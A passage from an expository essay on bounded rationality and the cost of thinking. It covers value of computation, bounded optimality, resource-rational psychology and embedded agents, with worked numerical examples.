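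Another problem is that the probability axioms rule out the credence of 0.5. They allow only a credence of 0 or 1 in the digit, and the formula gives 0 for either, so a reasoner who obeyed the axioms would never pay to compute anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Leonard Savage suspected but could not prove that a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would "entail paradox". Good later suggested imagining an accomplice who knows the answer but reveals only part of what he knows. A reasoner can be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows, but the encyclopedia notes that this changes the subject of the uncertainty. A logical inductor's price could supply the 0.5 if the digits are unpredictable, but only after an unknown amount of computation.

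### The value of a computation

Around 1990 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned Good's idea into a method for controlling programs. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines their value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the program should stop computing and act.

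Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, analyse this as a series of choices. At each point the agent can run one more computation at a fixed cost, or stop and take the option that now looks best. They prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In the bet on pi, perfect information is worth 0.2, so if each computation costs 0.001, the best policy runs at most 200 computations on average.

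One of their examples shows why planning a single step ahead is not enough. A familiar option succeeds with probability 1/2. Another succeeds with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and the agent thinks these equally likely. It can simulate the second option as often as it likes. If a success is worth 1 and each simulation costs 0.005, four possible policies do as follows:

| When to stop simulating | Expected payoff | Expected cost | Net |
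|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| After one simulation | 0.528 | 0.005 | 0.523 |
| When successes or failures lead by two | 0.550 | 0.018 | 0.532 |
| When either leads by three | 0.565 | 0.035 | 0.530 |

An agent that considers only the next computation stops after one simulation. A second result could at most return the score to a tie, where both options look equally good, so it could not improve the choice by itself. The best policy is to continue until one side leads by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average but has no upper limit. In about one case in 3,300, the score is still tied after 20 simulations. The agent has then spent 0.1, more than the 0.083 that knowing the true probability from the start would have been worth. It should still continue, because it cannot recover what it has spent and its position is otherwise the same as at the start.

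Simulating an action also differs from taking it. Hay and colleagues criticize a well-known Go-playing method for choosing which moves to simulate with a rule designed for slot machines. Trying a bad slot machine costs money, so the rule avoids options that look poor, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Similarly, an agent with a good enough model could find out what a dangerous button does without pressing it.

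None of this stops the regress, because finding the best policy for even a simple problem takes computation, and the analysis does not count that computation against the agent.

### The best program

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by comparing whole programs instead of individual computations. They start from a machine $M$, the set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of programs it can run, and a probability $p(E)$ for each environment $E$ it might face. If $V(l, M, E)$ is how well program $l$ does on that machine in that environment, a bounded-optimal program is one that achieves

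$$\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{E} p(E)\,V(l, M, E).$$

Any delay counts against a program because the world goes on while it runs. A chess program that searches every line to the end would choose perfect moves but lose on time under tournament rules. A given machine must have a best program because its memory can hold only finitely many different programs, but for a computer with eight megabytes that number is $2^{2^{26}}$.

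Suppose a machine will face many bets like the one on pi, and that half the digits are 1s. Half the digits cost 0.05 to compute and the others 0.5, regardless of their values. The machine can run any of three programs:

| Program | Average if checking costs 0.02 | Average if checking costs 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Always compute the digit | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Check the cost of computing, then decide | 0.655 | 0.575 |

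If checking whether thinking is worthwhile takes little computation, the best program does the check; otherwise it takes the 0.6 without thinking at all. Neither program has to justify its choice with a further calculation, because its score already accounts for all the computation it does. The programs also don't need a credence about any digit, since the figure of one half describes the environment.

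Russell and Subramanian applied the theory to a simulated mail sorter, which must read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. They gave it 40 neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Slower networks were more accurate but more likely to be interrupted before they had an answer. The best program ran several networks in order of increasing accuracy and, when the next letter arrived, used the answer from the last network to finish. Without extra hardware, it performed about 7 per cent better than the best single network at the best speed for the machinery, about six letters a minute.

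The best program can change with every detail of the machine or the timing, so they also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any other program on the original machine. One such program handles unknown deadlines by running the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. It needs a machine at most four times as fast, because if the deadline comes after $t$ seconds, the first run designed for at least $t$ seconds takes less than $2t$, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than $4t$ in total.

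### Resource rationality

Psychologists use the same idea to explain how people think. An essay on the website Edge argues that when people depart from classical rationality, the standard may be at fault. Someone who takes more than a few seconds to decide to pull a pedestrian out of a car's path has not decided well, however good the reasoning. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call a strategy resource-rational if it has the highest expected benefit, after a deduction for the time and effort it takes, of all the strategies the person's brain can carry out.

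Take Thorstad's example of the distant tree, in which the evidence and a person's memories both favour "pine" 70 per cent of the time. Suppose that reading each question takes her 20 seconds and recalling each case takes one second, and that she goes with the majority of the cases she recalls:

| Cases recalled | Right answers | Right answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None (a blind guess) | 50% | 90 |
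| 1 | 58% | 99 |
| 3 | 61% | 96 |
| 5 | 63% | 91 |

To get the most right answers per hour, she should stop after one case. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that people's tendency to decide from very few samples may be rational for this reason.

Lieder and colleagues tested the theory on anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates too close to the number they started from. They proposed that people adjust the starting number in small steps and stop when another step is not worth the time. In two experiments published in 2018, they separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether they had chosen the starting number themselves or the experimenters had supplied it.

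Here the theory predicted how behaviour would change when the costs of thinking changed. That is better evidence than a single strategy that looks efficient, because a researcher who is free to choose the cost of thinking can make many habits look optimal. In 2022 Frederick Callaway and colleagues used mouse movements to track how people plan ahead. People broadly followed the best strategy for their situation but also departed from it in systematic ways.

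Thomas Icard used the same standard in 2018 to ask when a reasoner should be approximately Bayesian, given the resources that computation uses. On this approach, obeying the probability axioms may turn out to be worth the computation it takes, but it isn't required from the start.

### The designer outside the machine

The bounded-optimal program is best for a particular distribution of environments. Someone has to supply that distribution and search the possible programs for the best one. The agent generally can't do either, because it is already running one of those programs. In Russell and Subramanian's theory, the designer also supplies the measure of success, and the agent need not represent it.

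Which program is best depends heavily on the distribution of environments. If the only environment is a single bet on one digit of pi, the best program has the answer built in. Only a designer who already knew the digit could identify this program, and we would learn nothing from its success about how to reason. MacFie, who also ranks programs by their expected results, acknowledges that including the analyst's own uncertainty in the model would create a regress. Bounded optimality therefore frees the agent from the regress by leaving the problem to the designer.

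Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, object that Russell and Subramanian's agent is still separate from its world. Its world cannot damage its memory or switch it off. In their own theory, the environment runs the agent's program and can change it at any time. The designer chooses only the first version of the program, $\pi_1$, which can be at most $l$ bits long. If $\rho$ gives the probabilities of what the environment will do next, the value of a history up to step $t-1$ is

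$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr],$$

where $u$ is the utility of the history so far and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step $t$. The best agent is the $\pi_1$ with the highest value. The formula needs no separate time limit, since the environment determines how much computing the agent can do.

One of their examples takes place in the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Gliders from outside may destroy the heart. The best starting pattern is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to learn about its surroundings and dodge gliders. After the first few steps, there may be no clear boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid.

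This describes an embedded agent much better, but it still depends on an outside designer. Orseau and Ring say that "genuine choice" belongs only to whatever process writes the first program. They also admit that we know very little about $\rho$, which has to describe our universe. They avoid the problem of an agent that reasons about itself by scoring every possible agent from outside and selecting the best, whether or not that agent solves the problem.

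The problem also arises when the agent has to do the reasoning. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarizes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that can rewrite themselves and regard their future versions as an ordinary part of the world. In one model based on formal logic, a naive approach lets the agent put off an important task forever because, roughly, it can always reason that a later version will do it.

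### Evolution, training and learning

The objection doesn't apply to some machines, because they have a designer. The engineers of a mail sorter can measure how often letters arrive and how accurate each network is. Russell and Subramanian prove that small errors in this process do only limited harm. If each learned network is within 0.02 of the best network of its speed, and each estimate of accuracy is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program is within 0.04 of the best program.

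Natural selection can take the place of a designer who knows the distribution. It tries variants in the actual environment and keeps those that do well, and training a neural network works in a similar way. This may explain why animals and trained networks often think for about the right length of time. But such a process compares only the variants it happens to produce, and only in past environments. Suppose it has selected the program that checks how hard each digit is to compute, losing 0.02 per check, and hard digits then become nine times as common as easy ones. The program's average falls to 0.595, so it would now do better to take the 0.6 every time. Its past success does not reveal this change.

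An agent can also learn which computations are worth doing. *Learning to select computations* describes reasoning as a decision process in which the states are the agent's beliefs, the actions are computations, and the rewards reflect the computations' costs and benefits. The agent can then learn a policy for thinking as it would learn any other skill, and spread the effort of learning over many decisions. In the example with three programs, checking gains 0.055 per bet over always taking the 0.6. If the agent lost 55 in failed experiments while learning this, it would recover the loss after 1,000 bets.

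Learning of this kind considerably weakens the objection for problems that recur. It helps less with a problem that comes up once, and the agent still needs some rule for how much effort to put into learning. Russell and Subramanian's learning procedure runs outside the agent. They expect that an agent whose program is too small to settle on one good design would have to keep rewriting itself as each version became obsolete. It would then be much like Simon's house seller, who never knows the distribution of offers and has to keep adjusting her price.
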